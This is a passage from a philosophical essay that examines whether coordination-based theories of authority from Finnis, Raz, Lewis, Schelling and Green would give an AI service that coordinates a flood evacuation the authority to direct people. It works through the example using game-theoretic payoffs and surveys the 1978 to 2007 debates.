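# Whether coordination accounts of authority give authority to whichever agent coordinates best, including an AI

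## The question, and how a conspicuous plan gives people a reason to follow it

In legal and political philosophy, a coordination account of authority holds that a person or body has authority because it can settle coordination problems. A coordination problem is a situation in which each person does best by acting as the others do, and more than one shared pattern would work. In driving, for example, it hardly matters whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but people die if some do one and some do the other. Someone who can get everyone to drive on the same side does them a real service, and the legal philosopher John Finnis even holds that whoever can coordinate a community should govern it. Defenders of such views have usually had legislatures, courts and officials in mind, but the ability they describe is not obviously confined to human beings. An AI system that can send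 the same message to everyone at once may have a good deal of it.

Suppose a town has to evacuate before a flood. One road leads north and another south, and either will do as long as everyone takes the same one. If the residents split up, the two streams of cars will block each other at the only junction. Neither the town hall nor the police can reach all the residents in time, but an AI service on the residents' phones can. It tells them to take the North road and that everyone is getting the same message, and they all go north. Nobody appointed the service to do this, and it has no information about the two roads that the residents lack.

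By the time the last car leaves, the service has at least got people to do as it told them. It may also have had the power to give them a duty, so that its message made it wrong for a resident to drive south. Or it may have had a right to direct the evacuation, so that a resident who drove south anyway has to answer to the service for doing so. These claims are easy to confuse, and philosophers have developed terms to distinguish them.

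### Being obeyed and having authority

An agent has de facto authority when people generally obey it, whether or not they ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) adds a condition: subjects must obey because many of them, or at least the officials among them, think the ruler also has authority in the moral sense. The flood service might not meet that condition, since a resident can drive north merely because she expects everyone else to be on the North road, without any opinion about the service's rights. The service does have de facto authority in the looser sense, for an evening.

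Practical authority is the power to give others a duty to act by telling them to. On the usual view, a legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to slow down. Theoretical authority is the standing of an expert whose judgment is a reason for belief, as when a doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something about her illness. The flood service might also have theoretical authority, if it forecast rivers better than anyone in town. But a forecast gives no reason to choose one adequate road over another, so expertise about floods cannot be what makes the instruction to go north binding, if anything does.

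Philosophers class practical authority as a normative power, an ability to change what people owe by following some recognised procedure. A person who makes a promise, for example, takes on a duty by saying certain words. A normative power is narrower than the ability to change what people have reason to do. Someone who parks a lorry across the South road gives the whole town a reason to drive north, but nobody would call that an exercise of authority. A large part of the question is whether the service's message is more like the speed limit or more like the lorry.

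Legitimate authority is practical authority that is morally justified. Some theorists also require a right to rule, which gives the ruler a claim corresponding to the subjects' duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists a weaker status, being justified in issuing directives and enforcing them by coercion, regardless of anyone else's duties. The flood service enforces nothing, so this status matters less to its case than the power to create duties and the right to rule.

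An authoritative instruction is also supposed to change how its recipient deliberates. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff described obedience as doing what someone says because he says it, and most theorists accept at least that the reason to comply comes from the instruction's source and not its content. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose account most later writers start from, went further and argued that authoritative instructions are preemptive reasons, which replace some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed with them. On his analysis, a preemptive reason combines a reason to do the act with a second-order reason not to act on certain other considerations for or against it. Which considerations are excluded depends on the authority's scope. A manager's instruction may displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection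 that the task is dangerous. Likewise, if the flood message were preemptive, a resident should disregard the fact that his sister lives to the south, but presumably not the news that the northern bridge has collapsed.

This is a lot of power for one agent to have over another. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the underlying problem as how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. On a coordination account, the justification has to come from the benefit of everyone ending up on the same road, so it matters exactly how a message gets them there.

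### Signs, bystanders and expectations

The explanation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Schelling starts with a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on where to meet. The husband cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure it is obvious. Schelling called such a place a focal point. A focal point has salience, which means it stands out from the other options and so leads people to expect others to choose it.

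He tried the idea on acquaintances, a sample he admits was unscientific. Asked to meet a stranger in New York with no place or hour arranged, a majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. People coordinate much more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who picked the house all met, while the four who picked crossroads each chose a different one.

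People can have a reason to follow a conspicuous plan whatever its merits. Schelling imagines a sign on the wall that tells the players of a matching game which letter to choose if in doubt. He thinks they would follow it, since people in their position cannot be choosy about where their signal comes from. He extends the thought to people who give directions. A bystander who steps into a jammed intersection and begins to direct traffic has only the power of suggestion, yet drivers let him favour some cars over others, because even the cars he treats worst get through sooner than they would have without him. The dancers at a square dance may dislike every dance the caller picks, but as long as he has the microphone, nobody can dance anything else. The flood service is in much the same position as the caller, because its instructions are the ones everyone hears.

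In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of social convention on Schelling's games. His definition of a coordination problem is stricter than the rough one above. The people involved must have interests that mostly coincide, and there must be at least two combinations of actions in which each person would do worse by switching alone and nobody would gain if any one of the others switched alone. So each person wants to do his part if the rest do theirs, and also wants the rest to do theirs.

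People reach one of these combinations through expectations that fit together. I drive north because I expect you to, and I may expect you to because I think you expect me to. Lewis explains how such expectations can nest to any depth, though he doubts that people often get beyond the fourth level. They don't need deeper levels to coordinate. When two people make an appointment face to face, each sees the other hear it, and sees the other seeing that, which gives them several levels of matching expectations at once. A message that everyone receives, and that everyone knows everyone receives, should work similarly.

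Lewis also distinguishes promises from plain declarations of intention. A promise changes what the outcomes are worth to the person who makes it, because breaking it would now be worse for him. If the promise is solemn enough, it removes the coordination problem, because he will do what he promised whatever the others do. A declaration leaves the worth of every outcome as it was, and the speaker may even keep the right to change his mind, but it still works because it changes what the others expect. The flood message is a declaration. It carries no fine or reward and does not widen the North road, so it changes only what each resident expects of the others.

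### North or South

In a two-person version of the town, Nora would rather go north and Sam would rather go south, but both care more about ending up on the same road than about which road it is.

| | Sam goes north | Sam goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora goes north** | Nora 3, Sam 2 | Nora 0, Sam 0 |
| **Nora goes south** | Nora 0, Sam 0 | Nora 2, Sam 3 |

Schelling ran this same game for dollars, with heads and tails instead of roads. The game also meets Lewis's requirement that interests mostly coincide, because the two players' payoffs differ by at most 1 within a cell but by as much as 3 between cells. The proportion is the same in one of Lewis's meeting-place examples.

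Let p be Nora's estimate of the chance that Sam goes north. Going north is then worth 3p to her on average, and going south is worth 2(1 − p), so she prefers north when 3p > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.4. Sam makes the same calculation with the prizes reversed. If q is his estimate of the chance that Nora goes north, he prefers north when 2q > 3(1 − q), or q > 0.6.

Suppose there is no message, and each thinks the other equally likely to go either way. North is worth 1.5 to Nora and South is worth 1, so she goes north. Sam's figures are reversed, so he goes south. Both get nothing, although each made the better choice given their beliefs.

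Suppose the message raises both estimates to 0.9. For Nora, North is now worth 2.7 and South 0.2. For Sam, North is worth 1.8 and South 0.3. Both go north. Sam would still rather have met Nora on the South road, but he is nearly sure that she won't be there. Any announcement that raises both estimates above 0.6 would also send them both north, without changing any number in the table.

Schelling's players behaved roughly as the arithmetic suggests. Of the 22 people who stood to gain more from heads, 16 (73 per cent) chose it, as did 15 (68 per cent) of the 22 who stood to gain more from tails. Those shares were high enough to make heads the better choice for each side, given what the other side did. Schelling points out that they would all have scored zero if everyone had held out for the $3.

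If Sam gets the message but believes that Nora's phone is dead, his estimate of what she will do stays at 0.5 and he still does better by driving south. For the message to change his decision, he has to think that she has heard it too, and it helps if he thinks she knows he has. The flood service has this kind of reach, but the town hall doesn't.

The confidence people need also depends on how bad a mismatch would be for them. Lewis gives cases in which a person should play his part only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will. In the flood, if Sam's payoff from being alone on the North road were −7 instead of 0, his threshold would rise from 0.6 to about 0.83. A message good enough to settle where two friends have dinner may therefore not be good enough to get anyone to act in an emergency. Lewis's extreme case is a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand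 men if every one of them sends him $10. Each would gain enormously if all paid, but Lewis would keep his $10 because he could never be sure enough that the other 999 would pay.

### Who gets the 3, and what a rival does

If the service had said "south", the same arithmetic would have led both of them to go south, and Sam would have got the 3. The announcer therefore makes the coordination possible and also decides who benefits more from it. In a real town, the choice might determine whose relatives are near the shelter or whose shop is on the route, and nothing in the mechanism leads the announcer to choose fairly.

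In one of Schelling's problems, a man has lost $16 and another has found it. The loser offers a reward of $2, the finder wants half, and neither gets anything unless the claims they separately write down are compatible. A mediator suggests $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, then leaves. All fifteen people who tried the problem, on both sides, wrote down the mediator's figures. Schelling does not think the outcomes of such games are especially fair. He thinks people accept them because they have no other point to agree on. He also notes that it can help to be able to send messages but not receive them. If a parachutist radios that he is staying where he is and that his receiver is broken, his partner has to do all the walking to meet him. A broadcaster that takes no replies would seem to have the same advantage over its audience.

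Some evidence suggests that this power weakens when people can respond to each other. The American Economic Association describes an experiment in which two players had 90 seconds to claim disks of different value. The results were mixed, and in many pairs both players held out for the most valuable disk until one gave way just before time ran out. In one lopsided version, though, the player on the left, whose only advantage was psychological, averaged 10 per cent more money than the player on the right over 72 matches. The effect was modest, but the losing players could see what was happening and push back, unlike residents facing a flood with no other channel of communication.

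The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a correlated equilibrium, in which people tie their choices to a signal they can all observe. If Nora and Sam watch one coin and agree to go north on heads and south on tails, they always meet, and each gets 2.5 on average. If they instead choose independently at random, with odds that give neither a reason to change, they miss each other more than half the time and average only 1.2 each. The coin therefore coordinates them as well as the service does and divides the gains more evenly. Yet nobody supposes that the coin has authority over them, so anyone who defends a coordination account has to explain what the service has that the coin lacks.

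A second service, just as prominent, could also undermine the announcer's power by telling everyone to go south. Suppose Nora and Sam hear both messages, and each knows the other has heard both. Unless they agree on which one counts, their estimates drift back towards 0.5, where Nora drives north, Sam drives south, and they get nothing. Lewis makes the general point that when options stand out in different ways, people can coordinate only if they attach similar importance to those ways. Schelling found something similar in his tax problem, where two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax of $25 without talking. Most chose shares in proportion to income. When he added family sizes and spending habits to the question, most chose an even split instead, because the extra information made the proportional split stand out less.

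The ability to coordinate people thus depends partly on others being unable to communicate with them. The flood service can coordinate the town because no one else can reach everyone in time. Whoever holds that position also has a motive to keep it that way. Schelling remarks that a player who expects the obvious solution to favour him may want to destroy communication rather than improve it.

### From a reason to a duty

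For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in a recurring situation. People conform to it, expect one another to conform, and want to conform as long as the others do, though a different regularity would have worked if everyone had followed that one. A single evacuation is therefore not yet a convention. But suppose the river floods every spring and each year the town takes the road the service names. Lewis treats precedent as another source of salience, so "take the road the service names" could become a convention, much as drivers tie their movements to the colour of a traffic light. By then the service might no longer need to be the only channel, because people would look to it on the strength of having done so the year before.

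Would people also have a duty to follow the plan? Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor object that Lewis's definition of convention describes how people behave but not how they should behave. Lewis had anticipated this objection. He argued that someone who breaks a convention acts against his own preferences and everyone else's, so others have grounds to reproach him, and that conventions tend to become norms. The table partly supports him. If Nora is already on the North road and Sam drives south, he loses 2 and she loses 3, and he plausibly owes it to her not to do that. Gilbert replies that a population could keep up a Lewis convention without treating it as a norm at all. Even if Sam has a duty, he appears to owe it to Nora, and he would have had the same duty if a coin toss or an old habit had sent her north.

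Nothing in the example preempts Sam's other reasons either. His liking for the South road stayed in the calculation and was outweighed, 0.3 to 1.8. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz and the political philosopher Leslie Green make a similar objection to theories that base authority on valuable collective efforts. They argue that the value of contributing looks like an ordinary reason, to be weighed with the others. Raz still considers the ability to secure coordination a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities, perhaps the main one, because officials may be better than the rest of us at judging when coordination is worth having. His argument therefore depends on officials' judgment as well as their ability to get people to coordinate.

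The worry about AI comes from combining these ideas, which no published work appears to have done fully. Schelling and Lewis explain why people have a reason to follow whichever source they expect everyone else to follow. On the coordination accounts, the ability to settle coordination problems gives authority to whoever has it. If both are right, an AI service that made its plans the ones everyone expects everyone else to follow would have authority over the people who follow them, in a flood and perhaps in much else. It would have this authority even though they never agreed to it, even if it were no wiser or fairer than they are, and even if they had no way to remove it. A defender of the accounts has to either accept that result or name something the AI service lacks, such as the consent of the people it directs or some way for them to hold it to account, and then show that the governments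 he wanted to justify have it.

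## 1978 to 1989: The claim that whoever can coordinate a community should govern it

In 1978 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what separates a government from a gang that runs a district, since both give orders and use force on people who disobey. Her essay *On the Source of the Authority of the State* makes organised violent coercion the distinguishing mark of the state, so she could not say that the gang lacks authority because it relies on force. She could not appeal to how safe people feel either. In a passage that Christmas quotes in *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity*, she imagines living somewhere "rather smoothly run by the Mafia" and feeling no more threatened than people do under many governments.

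Anscombe's solution was that people who have a necessary task also have the rights they need to carry it out. Wilkinson (2025), in *Anscombe's Philosophy of Law*, explains this with two kinds of necessity. In a game where children pile their hands on top of one another, the players tell a child who pulls her hand from the bottom that she "must" put it on top. That "must" has force only within the game, and Anscombe thought that particular laws and legal rights similarly have force within a legal system. A whole practice can also be necessary, in the sense that people would miss some good or suffer some evil without it. Bringing up children is necessary in this sense, and parents cannot do it unless their children obey them, so they have a right to obedience.

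On Wilkinson's reading, the task that justifies a government is protecting people. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* column describes the task more narrowly, as punishing those who inflict violence on others. Either way, a crime syndicate could become a real government if it started doing this task, and a government that stopped could lapse into banditry.

Anscombe's argument explains why a right to direct people might come with a necessary task, but it leaves open who has the task. In a family, it is usually obvious who should bring up the children. In the flooded town, it is less clear who should get everyone onto one road. The town hall arguably has that task but cannot carry it out, and nobody has assigned it to the AI service, which can.

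### Finnis's principle

Finnis gave an answer two years later in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He starts by suggesting that a community of clever, public-spirited people might need more authority than other people do, even though they would not cheat or make foolish mistakes. They would keep finding new ways to promote the common good. Many of these would be reasonable but incompatible, and nothing would get done until someone chose among them.

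Finnis uses "coordination problem" more loosely than Lewis. His examples include how to educate children, how to manage natural resources and when to permit the use of force. Most of these problems have several reasonable solutions, none of which works unless people adopt it and exclude the others. He thinks a group can choose among them only by unanimity or by authority. Exchanging promises is a form of unanimity, since each party has to accept the terms. A whole political community can't reach unanimity, so it needs authority.

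Authority can arise without a ruler, as in Finnis's example of a customary rule in international law about warships passing through coastal waters. Governments may judge that some common rule would be better than none, and that a particular pattern of innocent passage would do. They may then notice that most states already follow and accept that pattern. If they also think that following settled practice is a good way for states to resolve such matters, they can conclude that the custom now binds them. The rule has authority, even though no one with authority made it, because states can solve a coordination problem by treating it as authoritative.

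But customs form slowly, and people may disagree about whether one exists yet. Finnis says the need for someone to settle matters faster is especially plain when military, economic or ecological disaster threatens. He then says that authority belongs with those who "can in fact effectively settle co-ordination problems for that community". He calls this the first and most fundamental principle for locating authority, though not the last word.

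Finnis argues from a claim about value and a claim about fact. The first is that authority is good because a community cannot realise its common good without it. The second is that people will, by and large, do what a particular person or body says, in preference to any rival and despite their own differing wishes. Together these claims create a presumption that the person or body has authority, and that its directives exclude some of people's other reasons for acting, as Raz's preemptive reasons do. Effectiveness would prove nothing without the claim about value, but given that claim, Finnis calls the "sheer fact of effectiveness" presumptively decisive, though the presumption can be defeated.

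Finnis argues that a ruler can have authority without the community's prior consent. He traces the opposite view to the seventeenth-century cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who reasoned that nature requires government but picks out no particular ruler, so the power to govern must belong to the people as a whole. Finnis accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. Communities need authority because their members disagree, and giving authority to the whole community doesn't settle whose decision the members should follow. He also quotes the fifteenth-century English judge Sir John Fortescue, who observed that nearly all realms began in usurpation. Fortescue thought that bad men could still establish a rightful power to govern, because people need government whoever founds it.

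Before any of this can happen, people have to agree on whose instructions to follow. Finnis sees this as a separate and exhausting coordination problem. Would-be rulers use fear and favours to win over people who don't recognise their merits. Once in power, they usually begin by setting rules for succession, so that the struggle need not be repeated. Finnis lists many other motives for going along with a ruler, including respect for age, belief in a divine mission and the result of drawing lots. Some are more reasonable than others, but the presumption depends only on whether people comply, whatever their motives.

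Finnis had human rulers in mind. He speaks of a person, a body or a "configuration of persons", and he describes authority as a responsibility. But neither half of his argument requires the ruler to be human, and he allows customs to have authority although a custom is not a person. He did not apply the principle to AI himself, but it extends easily to an AI service that can in fact get a town to follow its plan. He could also distinguish the service from the coin in the previous section, which coordinated Nora and Sam equally well. The coin can choose between two roads that someone has already listed, but it cannot notice that the river is rising or send new instructions when a bridge fails, so it can settle very few of a community's problems.

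### What defeats the presumption

Finnis names several things that can defeat the presumption. Rulers have authority only for the sake of the common good, so they misuse it when they give orders for their own advantage, for their friends or faction, or out of malice. If the flood service chose the North road because the service's owner has a petrol station there, the choice would be defective in this way. The order could still be harmless, because the North road is adequate and Finnis allows that an improperly motivated law may happen to be just and even useful.

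Finnis also limits the means a ruler may use. He holds that there are several basic goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, and that no one may choose to destroy or damage any of them to bring about some other good. The service therefore could not deliberately strand a family on the South road to show everyone else that it was blocked, even if more people escaped as a result. In his later introduction to the essays in *Philosophy of Law*, Finnis (2011) makes the same demand of authority in general, saying that its means must be effective and must also respect the other goods they affect.

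Another limit is that people who already have a constitution should normally comply with a purported ruler only if the constitution designates that ruler as the lawful one. On an ordinary day this would rule out the flood service, because the town has a mayor with legal powers and the service has none. But Finnis makes an exception for emergencies in which officials or citizens ought to bypass the law. In those cases, he says, the source of authority reverts to its ultimate basis, the ability to settle coordination problems. A flood that leaves the town hall unable to reach anyone could well be such a case. So the strongest limit on unappointed coordinators may lapse in emergencies, when they are likely to appear.

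Finnis gives consent a small role. As a rule of thumb, someone's directive has authority when reasonable subjects, thinking of the common good, would judge that they ought to consent to it. Residents who thought about the flood would probably agree that they ought to accept one announced route, so the service would pass this test without consulting them.

### The river

Finnis and Raz then disagreed about whether it matters who or what sets up a cooperative scheme. Raz had argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that people have no general obligation to obey the law, even in a good society with a just legal system. In one of his examples, a river will be clean if enough people stop polluting it, and each person then has a moral reason to do his part. Law can help by publicizing the scheme and punishing those who won't join. But Raz held that the moral reason comes entirely from the fact that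 people are cooperating, so it makes no difference whether the cooperation was started by a law, started by enthusiasts using propaganda, or developed by itself.

This would be awkward for anyone who thinks that coordinating people gives one authority over them. If Raz is right, whoever started the scheme has given the participants an occasion to cooperate, but they have no duty to do something just because that person says so. The flood service could likewise prompt people to cooperate, as a persuasive leaflet might, without having authority over them.

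Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, replied that Raz had treated a clean river as the only good in question. A community might keep the river pure, so that it is beautiful, drinkable and full of fish. It might use the river as a free sewer, which is cheap for producers and needs no policing. It might let people pollute as much as they like for a fee and spend the money on other sources of drinking water. Or it might permit limited pollution under supervision. Suppose a quarter of the population prefers each option. The schemes with rules cannot produce their benefits if only a quarter of the people comply. Nearly everyone has to follow the same scheme, including the three-quarters who would have preferred another, and they will do so only if they accept the procedure that selected it.

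Finnis then imagines a farmer on the riverbank who thinks a ban on pollution is a mistake. It will cost him money, and he believes it will hurt the national economy by burdening exporters whose foreign competitors face no such rule. A campaign against pollution, even one run by the government, does not give him sufficient reason to stop polluting. Seeing his neighbours stop does not either, because he thinks they are misguided too.

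Once a law forbids pollution, the farmer can reason differently. The same legal system stops his neighbours from burning down his barns, makes buyers pay for his produce and collects the taxes that support farm prices. He gets these benefits because other people obey laws that they may dislike, so in fairness he should obey this one. He also thinks that voting is a fair way to settle national questions. He expects the losers to comply when his side wins, and this time his side lost. Finnis calls the law a "seamless web" because it links all of a person's burdens and benefits, so he cannot pick among them. The campaigners have imposed a burden on the farmer, but under the same law they also bear burdens for the sake of the community.

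Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, answered in the same issue of the journal. He agreed that the law does not permit people to pick and choose which laws to obey. But he argued that this settles what they may do only if they already have an obligation to obey the law, which was the point in dispute. This charge of circularity seems a little harsh, since the farmer's argument starts from benefits he has received and not from a duty to obey. In reply to that argument, Raz doubted that people owe anything for benefits they never requested and could not refuse. He also thought that even people who ought to contribute their share do nothing unfair when they break a law without harming anyone or taking anything from a public good.

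He also pointed out that lawmakers make mistakes just as farmers do. A general duty to obey might save the river from a mistaken farmer, but the community could lose as much through mistaken laws on the treatment of old-age pensioners or the mentally ill.

Raz's most direct reply was to ask what has happened to the scheme ten years later. If everyone has forgotten it and pollutes as before, the farmer achieves nothing by keeping his own waste out of the water, although the law is still in force. If the scheme has become established practice, he has a reason to comply. The law is the same in both cases and only the practice differs, so his reason must come from the practice. Raz accepted that the law mattered at the start, because it brought about cooperation where there had been none, but he denied that this gave people a standing obligation to obey it.

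### A law or a campaign?

In his reply to Raz, Finnis distinguishes the law from a campaign that a farmer may ignore, and the flood service seems to belong with the campaign. The farmer may ignore the campaign because its demands have no connection with the other benefits and burdens in his life. The service's message also lacks this connection, since residents have had nothing from the service before and have not voted on its plans. Finnis also says that the law deserves its special status because it works through stable and general rules, imposes its solutions on free-riders and restrains the officials who apply them. He calls this quality of a whole legal system its "general salience". The service is conspicuous for one evening but has none of these features.

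Unlike the farmer, who would rather have no scheme than this one, the residents want some plan to succeed. None of them wants two streams of cars to jam at the junction, so they have a reason to follow the message even if fairness does not come into it. Suppose, though, that a resident could save ten minutes by driving south, but would hold up the others. He should not do it, because he would wrong the other drivers. But on Finnis's argument about the farmer, he has no further duty of fairness to follow the service as such.

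A service that did much more could come closer to having the farmer's kind of claim on people. If it had spent years directing traffic, rationing water in droughts and scheduling deliveries, each resident would have benefited many times from others' compliance and put up with some inconvenient instructions in return. Finnis's argument about fairness would then start to apply to its instructions as a whole, provided the service worked by public and impartial rules. The service would still lack anything like the vote that the farmer thought he should respect. Finnis did not consider such a case, but his reply to Raz appears to rule out authority for a bare coordinator but not for one that organises a large part of people's lives fairly.

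This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 book, in which a ruler could have authority before there was any legal order. Perhaps the book explains how someone can come to have authority where no law yet determines who has it, while the article explains why a particular statute binds a citizen in a working legal system. If so, the service's claim depends partly on whether the town's legal order is still functioning that evening.

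### Raz's test

In his reply to Finnis, Raz accepted that an ability to coordinate people could give someone authority over them. He gives the example of visitors ruining a stretch of countryside with barbecues. So many people do it that one person's restraint would make no difference. Then the government bans barbecues outside a few designated places. Because people can now expect the damage to stop, or at least to shrink enough for each person's restraint to count, a visitor has an obligation to obey. Raz says the law has authority in this case because "it can best arrange matters".

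Raz set out the general theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over another person is to show that the other person will probably act better on the reasons he already has if he accepts the directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to act on those reasons directly. As Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz thought that authorities serve to mediate between people and the reasons that apply to them. On this view, an authority should base its directives on its subjects' reasons, and subjects who follow a directive should not count those reasons a second time.

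Someone can pass this test by knowing more than others. Government experts on dangerous tools are usually more reliable than the workers who use them, so the workers should follow the safety regulations. But authority of this kind varies from person to person. Raz says if he were the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, the law would have no authority over him on drug safety.

An agent can also pass Raz's test by being able to coordinate people, and individual expertise matters less here. Even a resident who knows a great deal about floods cannot get the whole town onto one road through that knowledge alone. Nora and Sam met only when they followed the message. Each then acted better on reasons they already had, so the flood service seems to meet the test for that decision.

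It would not meet the test for everyone in every respect. Raz notes that legislators must write laws simple enough for people to understand and for officials to enforce without corruption or harassment. Someone who sees what such a law is for may have reason to do more than it requires, and sometimes no reason to follow a particular detail. Similarly, a resident who lives beyond the junction on the south side and whose car could not obstruct anyone might have no reason to drive back and join the queue going north.

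Raz also held that a political authority can be legitimate only if it has de facto power. He argued that the case for political authorities rests largely on their ability to solve coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas, in which each person gains by not cooperating although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Rulers can do this only if people generally obey. Sam, for instance, did better to ignore the message when he believed Nora's phone was dead. A service with an excellent plan but few listeners would therefore fail the normal justification thesis, because people would act less well on their own reasons by following it.

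Raz makes effectiveness a requirement for political authority, while Finnis treats it as enough unless something defeats the presumption. Finnis also asks who should settle a community's problems in general, whereas Raz asks whether a particular person would do better by following a particular authority on a given range of matters. On Raz's test, the service could have authority over most of the town for one evening without acquiring any right to govern it. Egoumenides, in *Philosophical Anarchism and Political Obligation*, quotes Raz's warning that a complete justification must provide valid reasons in an authority's favour and also show that reasons against accepting the authority do not defeat them. Raz added further conditions in later work.

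### Does coordination need authority at all?

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz had argued that an authority can secure coordination only if people defer to its judgment instead of acting on their own view of the balance of reasons. Green objected in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983) that people can solve a coordination problem without preemptive reasons. In *Authority and Convention* (1985), he added that many conventions need no authority. English speakers, for instance, coordinate on the meanings of words although no one has the power to impose them.

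Sam's decision supports the objection. The message changed his mind without preempting his preference for the South road, because he only needed to treat it as information about what Nora was likely to do. Raz's normal justification thesis is vulnerable to the same objection. If residents do just as well by using the message as information, they gain nothing by accepting it as an authoritative directive.

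Raz could answer that deference makes coordination more reliable. When a mismatch would do great harm, Sam has to be especially sure that Nora will go north before he does so himself. He can be that sure if he knows that she simply does what the service tells her, but he may not be if he knows that she is still weighing its message against her own preference for a road. A town whose residents defer will therefore get out more dependably than one whose residents weigh the message for themselves, which gives residents a reason to want everyone to defer. But a resident who has already decided to go north because she expects the others to do so has no obvious need to defer as well, so the answer meets only part of Green's objection.

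Finnis conceded to Green that coordination problems in the strict sense cannot explain why a community needs law. Once the players in such a game have identified a solution, he argued, no one has any motive to depart from it, and departing would be irrational rather than wrong. He denied that this counted against his own view, because he had never meant "coordination problem" in that sense, though he admitted that he should have drawn the distinction much more explicitly in 1980. His broader definition covers any situation in which large numbers of people could benefit significantly from coordinating, share enough interest to find some scheme for doing so attractive, and need to select one in a way that gets people to act on it.

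These broader problems are hard partly because people care about several goods that no single scale can measure. Suppose a person compares three plans for the river by three standards. The plans rank A, B, C for clean water, B, C, A for low administrative cost, and C, A, B for honest administration. If she compares the plans in pairs and favours the one that is better on most standards, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so whichever plan she picks, another beats it. Finnis argues that such cycles arise for individuals as well as for voters. People can escape them only by committing themselves to a choice that their rankings do not determine, and a community can do so only if its members accept a procedure for choosing. The farmer complies because he values fairness and good relations with his neighbours, which the payoffs in the standard game do not include.

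Other writers of the period tried to stay closer to game theory. Gans (1981), in *The Normativity of Law and Its Co-ordinative Function*, took the definition of a coordination problem from Lewis and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, but recognised that law does not deal with pure cases. He also held that coordination serves some further goal. Ullmann-Margalit's counterexample was a norm about what to wear on social occasions, where dressing alike seemed to her an end in itself. Gans answered that, by her own description, the norm had the goal of sparing people embarrassment. His point helps Finnis, since a coordinator who must serve a further goal can do so well or badly. Postema (1982), in *Coordination and Convention at the Foundations of Law*, applied convention to the foundations of a legal system, including the practices by which officials agree on what counts as law. On that approach,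 convention helps to explain how people converge on one source of instructions, which Finnis had described as a problem they must solve before anyone can rule.

Finnis returned to the dispute in a 1989 article, *Law as Co-ordination*. He argued that his critics had missed the point of the coordination thesis, which helps explain authority only if it is kept separate from game theory. He thought the thesis was useful mainly because it showed how law lets people coordinate for the common good without making them all take part in one national enterprise. Traffic law, for example, lets drivers share the roads while going to different places for their own reasons. In 2011 Finnis still held that a community must choose among incompatible but acceptable arrangements, and that its choice benefits people only if nearly all of them follow it, including those who would have chosen differently.

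Finnis's distinction answers Green, but it also weakens the link between coordinating people and having authority over them. In the strict sense of a coordination problem, the flood service plainly can coordinate people, but they may not need to treat it as an authority in order to benefit. In Finnis's broader sense, people do need an authority, but the service can't become one just by sending everyone the same message. Suppose it announced that the town should open a floodgate and flood one farmer's fields to save another's. The first farmer would know what everyone expected and could still refuse, because he would rather have no plan than that one. To settle such questions, the service would need people to accept its decisions even when they thought them wrong. If it ever had that acceptance, Finnis's principle would give it a presumptive claim to govern. In 2007, Green took the debate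 in a different direction by asking whether doing a necessary task well is enough to justify ruling at all.

In the evacuation, where either road will do, Finnis would probably say that the service has authority while the lawful officials cannot act, provided it serves the residents' common good and harms no one as a means. Raz would probably say that it has authority only over residents who do better by following it, and that most of them have reason to go north mainly because everyone else is going that way.

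## 2007: Green's test of the claim with traffic, occupation and delegation

Green's *The Duty to Govern* (*Legal Theory*, vol. 13, 2007) starts with the people who rule, whereas arguments about political authority usually start by asking what could give people a duty to obey. He read Finnis as holding that whoever can govern a community effectively has a duty to govern it, and that the right to rule comes from this duty. Green calls this justification task-efficacy because it rests on the ruler's ability to perform a necessary task.

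This reading fits what Finnis wrote in 1980. When he sums up how authority can arise without anyone's permission, he has the ruler conclude "I have the responsibility of ruling" before the subjects conclude that the ruler has authority. On this reading, Finnis argues from the need for authority and the fact of compliance that someone who can settle a community's problems has a duty to settle them. He then infers that, since nobody can do that unless people comply, whoever has the duty also has a right to direct people, and they have a duty to comply.

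Finnis treats effectiveness as enough for authority unless something defeats that presumption. Green therefore took him to hold that a certain kind of might makes right, namely the ability to get a community to act together for its own good. That ability is more attractive than the ability to hurt people.

Being able to do something useful does not usually give a person a duty to do it, and having a duty does not always bring a right to other people's help. A father has a duty to feed his children, but he has no right to order his neighbour to cook for them. Anscombe thought that a necessary task brings whatever rights it requires, and a defender of Finnis needs some version of that idea. The best reason to think it applies to governing is that the people who have to comply are also the people who benefit.

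### A crash and an occupation

Green considered two cases that favour the view. In one, a driver directs traffic around a crash. Suppose she stands where others can see her and waves them through the one open lane, a few from each direction at a time. If nobody else is doing this and she can do it safely, she probably ought to. The other drivers ought to stop when she holds up her hand, and it would be absurd for one of them to ask who appointed her.

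Schelling thought that a bystander in this position had only the power of suggestion, and Green's case does not clearly show that she has authority as well. A driver who pushes past her wrongs mainly the people coming the other way, whom he may hit or hold up. Her signal does not seem to add anything to that wrong. If she holds up her hand by mistake while the lane is plainly empty for half a mile, and a driver goes through with no risk to anyone, it is hard to see what he has done wrong. She also has no say over anything beyond that stretch of road, and she should step aside when the police arrive.

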